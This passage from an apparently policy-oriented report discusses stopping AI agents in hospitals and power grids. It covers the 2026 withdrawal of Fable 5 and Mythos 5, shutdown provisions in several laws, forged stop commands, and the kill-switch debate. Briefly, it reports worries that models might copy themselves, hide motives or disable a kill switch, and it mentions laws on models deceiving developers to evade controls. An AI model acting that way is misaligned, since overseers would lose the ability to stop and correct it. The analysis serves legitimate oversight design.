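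The database probably understates how often people stop AI systems successfully. If a bed manager notices a bad assignment and switches the agent off before anyone is hurt, nobody is likely to report it. The study is therefore better evidence of what was missing when harm occurred than of how often stopping works.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few infrastructure providers and organisations that defend against cyberattacks. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

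The government cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that no one had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. After Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, the government allowed access again in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

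The models could be stopped, but the technical means were too crude to exclude only the people named in the order. The authority to stop them came from export controls, which were not designed for that purpose. The two sides disagreed about what evidence was sufficient and whose assessment of the model should prevail.

The infrastructure providers that had Mythos 5 lost a defensive tool. A hospital running its agent on Fable 5 would have lost the agent, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Few hospitals could have come to depend on a model released three days earlier, but the same order a year later could have done much more harm. Ninety minutes is enough to transfer pending orders if staff have practised, but probably not to call in more bed managers at night. A hospital could switch the agent to an older model, but if staff hadn't tested the two together, the switch could introduce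 unknown faults in place of the suspected one.

### What the laws require

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies for governing AI. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Four of the seven apply to services, licences or breaches of safety duties, and only the laws of the European Union, Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system in operation. The table compares these with two American texts.

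| Legal text | What it requires or allows | Trigger | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers build in a way for overseers to halt a high-risk system in a safe state | Left to the overseer | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers suspend their use of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that it presents a risk | Postponed |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
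| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall a system, and agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident | In force |
| Montana's law on AI in critical infrastructure | Deployers write a risk management policy | Deployment of the system | In force |
| The federal AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers keep the ability to shut systems down, and Homeland Security can order them to use it | A defined incident | Not enacted |

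In the EU AI Act, the *provider* is the company that supplies a system under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or utility. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date would probably apply to the grid agent. The second could apply to the hospital agent if regulators treated its medication orders as the work of a medical device.

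Article 14(4)(e) comes closest to meeting the needs of an essential service, because it requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". But the Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez adds that whether an agent is in one depends on which part of it people stopped and what they preserved. A provider could reasonably claim that the hospital agent is in a safe state once it makes no further changes, even if it has ended a patient's insulin drip without ordering her injection.

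The two articles also leave the decision to stop with private organisations, and no public authority can press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Under Article 26(5), a hospital must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. However, the provider writes those instructions and knows more about the risks. The hospital must then inform the provider and the regulator, but these notification duties don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A stand-down drill would test whether it stops.

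Under the Act, a hospital also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. This could affect hospitals that build their own agents on a vendor's platform. They would have to provide a working way to stop a system whose model another company runs. The original provider must give them information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that this duty is meant for showing that the system complies with the Act, not for stopping it.

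Korea's law has a clearer trigger, but Perez doubts it would work in an emergency because so many agencies share the power and no dedicated institution supports it. He considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete among the national laws he studied. AI systems already running in Vietnamese health care when the law took effect in March 2026 have 18 months to comply, although the authority can ask for a system to be stopped sooner if it finds a risk of serious harm.

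The introduced version of Montana's bill SB 212 required a way to return infrastructure from AI to human control. The enacted version, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the deployer write a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system. In writing the policy, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework includes mechanisms for deactivating AI systems, but a Montana utility need not adopt them. A plan written to meet federal requirements also satisfies the law.

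U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would issue orders in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The House referred the bill to a subcommittee. A separate bill, which Moran introduced in June, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

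California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient of a report any power to stop the model.

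### Wrongful, forged and late stops

Making an agent easier to stop also makes it easier to stop by mistake. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

But people may not use a stop button even when it is marked. In February 2026, a man's shirt caught in an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and riders walked past him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Professionals hesitate too. Pilots are required to abandon unstable landing approaches,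 but they abandon only about 3% of them.

How widely a hospital should share the authority to stop its agent depends on how much damage a wrongful stop does. Suppose 200 staff can each stop the whole agent, and each does so wrongly once in ten years, which makes 20 wrongful stops a year. With the figures used earlier, a dangerous fault does 1,000 in damage and a stop does 50, so the wrongful stops do 1,000 a year. Each fault that staff catch prevents a net 950 in damage, so sharing the authority is worthwhile if they catch slightly more than one extra fault a year. If dependence on the agent raises the damage from a stop to 300, the wrongful stops do 6,000 a year and each fault caught prevents only 700, so staff would have to catch nearly nine extra faults a year.

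A hospital can avoid much of this cost by letting most staff pause the agent only on their own ward. If each pause cost 5, wrongful pauses would cost 100 a year. Catching one extra fault about every ten years would justify that, provided the pause contained the fault until the person in charge decided whether to stop the agent everywhere.

Forged stop commands need a different defence, because an attacker can choose the worst moment to send one. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. In the earlier ShutdownMod tests, some models that readily obeyed genuine requests were also easy to stop with forged ones. Perez wants a mechanism independent of the agent to decide whether a command is valid, by checking who sent it and whether they have the authority to give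 it.

Attackers can also target the stop mechanism. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. A hospital or utility therefore has to protect its stop system at least as well as the agent.

However, strict checks take time, and a doctor who has left her security token at home may be unable to stop an agent that is sending wrong doses. A hospital could require less proof for stops that do little harm, such as a pause on one ward, and more for a stop that would affect the whole hospital. On the grid, where even a quick check may take too long, engineers can authorise a stop in advance by setting limits at which an independent monitor switches to the fallback. Nobody then has to prove their identity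 in an emergency, but an attacker who could falsify the monitor's sensor readings could trigger the switch.

### The dispute over mandatory kill switches

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. A statement published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu adds that developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for higher-stakes uses. Perez found that agentic systems usually lacked the technical means to stop, which supports the first argument, although few of his cases were software agents.

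A kill switch might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models may copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. This objection is strong against a switch that relies on the model to obey, but weaker against one that revokes permissions or cuts off processors from outside, because the model would have to defeat those controls as well. An external switch still couldn't reach a copy running on someone else's computers.

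TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that use the models. For hospitals, this seems the more serious objection. If Homeland Security ordered an AI company to shut down a model, every hospital whose agent used it could lose the agent at once. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Perez also notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service.

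The bill also allows narrower measures. Homeland Security could order a developer to slow a system down or suspend one account or pattern of use, which could stop a group of attackers without stopping a hospital. That would work only if the developer could tell attackers from hospitals, and in June Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality. Requiring developers to be able to distinguish between users in this way might help hospitals more than requiring them to build a complete shutdown.

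Both sides can cite the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Supporters can point out that the government had to use an export rule because it had no proper power to stop a model. Opponents can reply that it stopped the models for everyone on evidence it never fully disclosed. A law could partly address the opponents' complaint. Perez proposes emergency orders that include reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire unless the government shows a continuing need, and set the conditions for resuming service. Affected parties would get a prompt review.

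California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left open what a developer should do if the disruption looked severe. Exempting hospitals and utilities would leave a suspect model running where it could do the most damage. Giving them a few hours' notice would be safer if they used the time to switch to a fallback, but too slow if the model was already causing harm.

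The federal bill would also miss some of the agents in this report. It applies only to developers above certain thresholds for computing power and revenue, so it probably would not cover a utility that trained a small model to control its own battery. That agent could still cause a blackout, and a switch at a large AI company would not stop it. The utility would have to bear the duty to maintain a working way to stop such agents.
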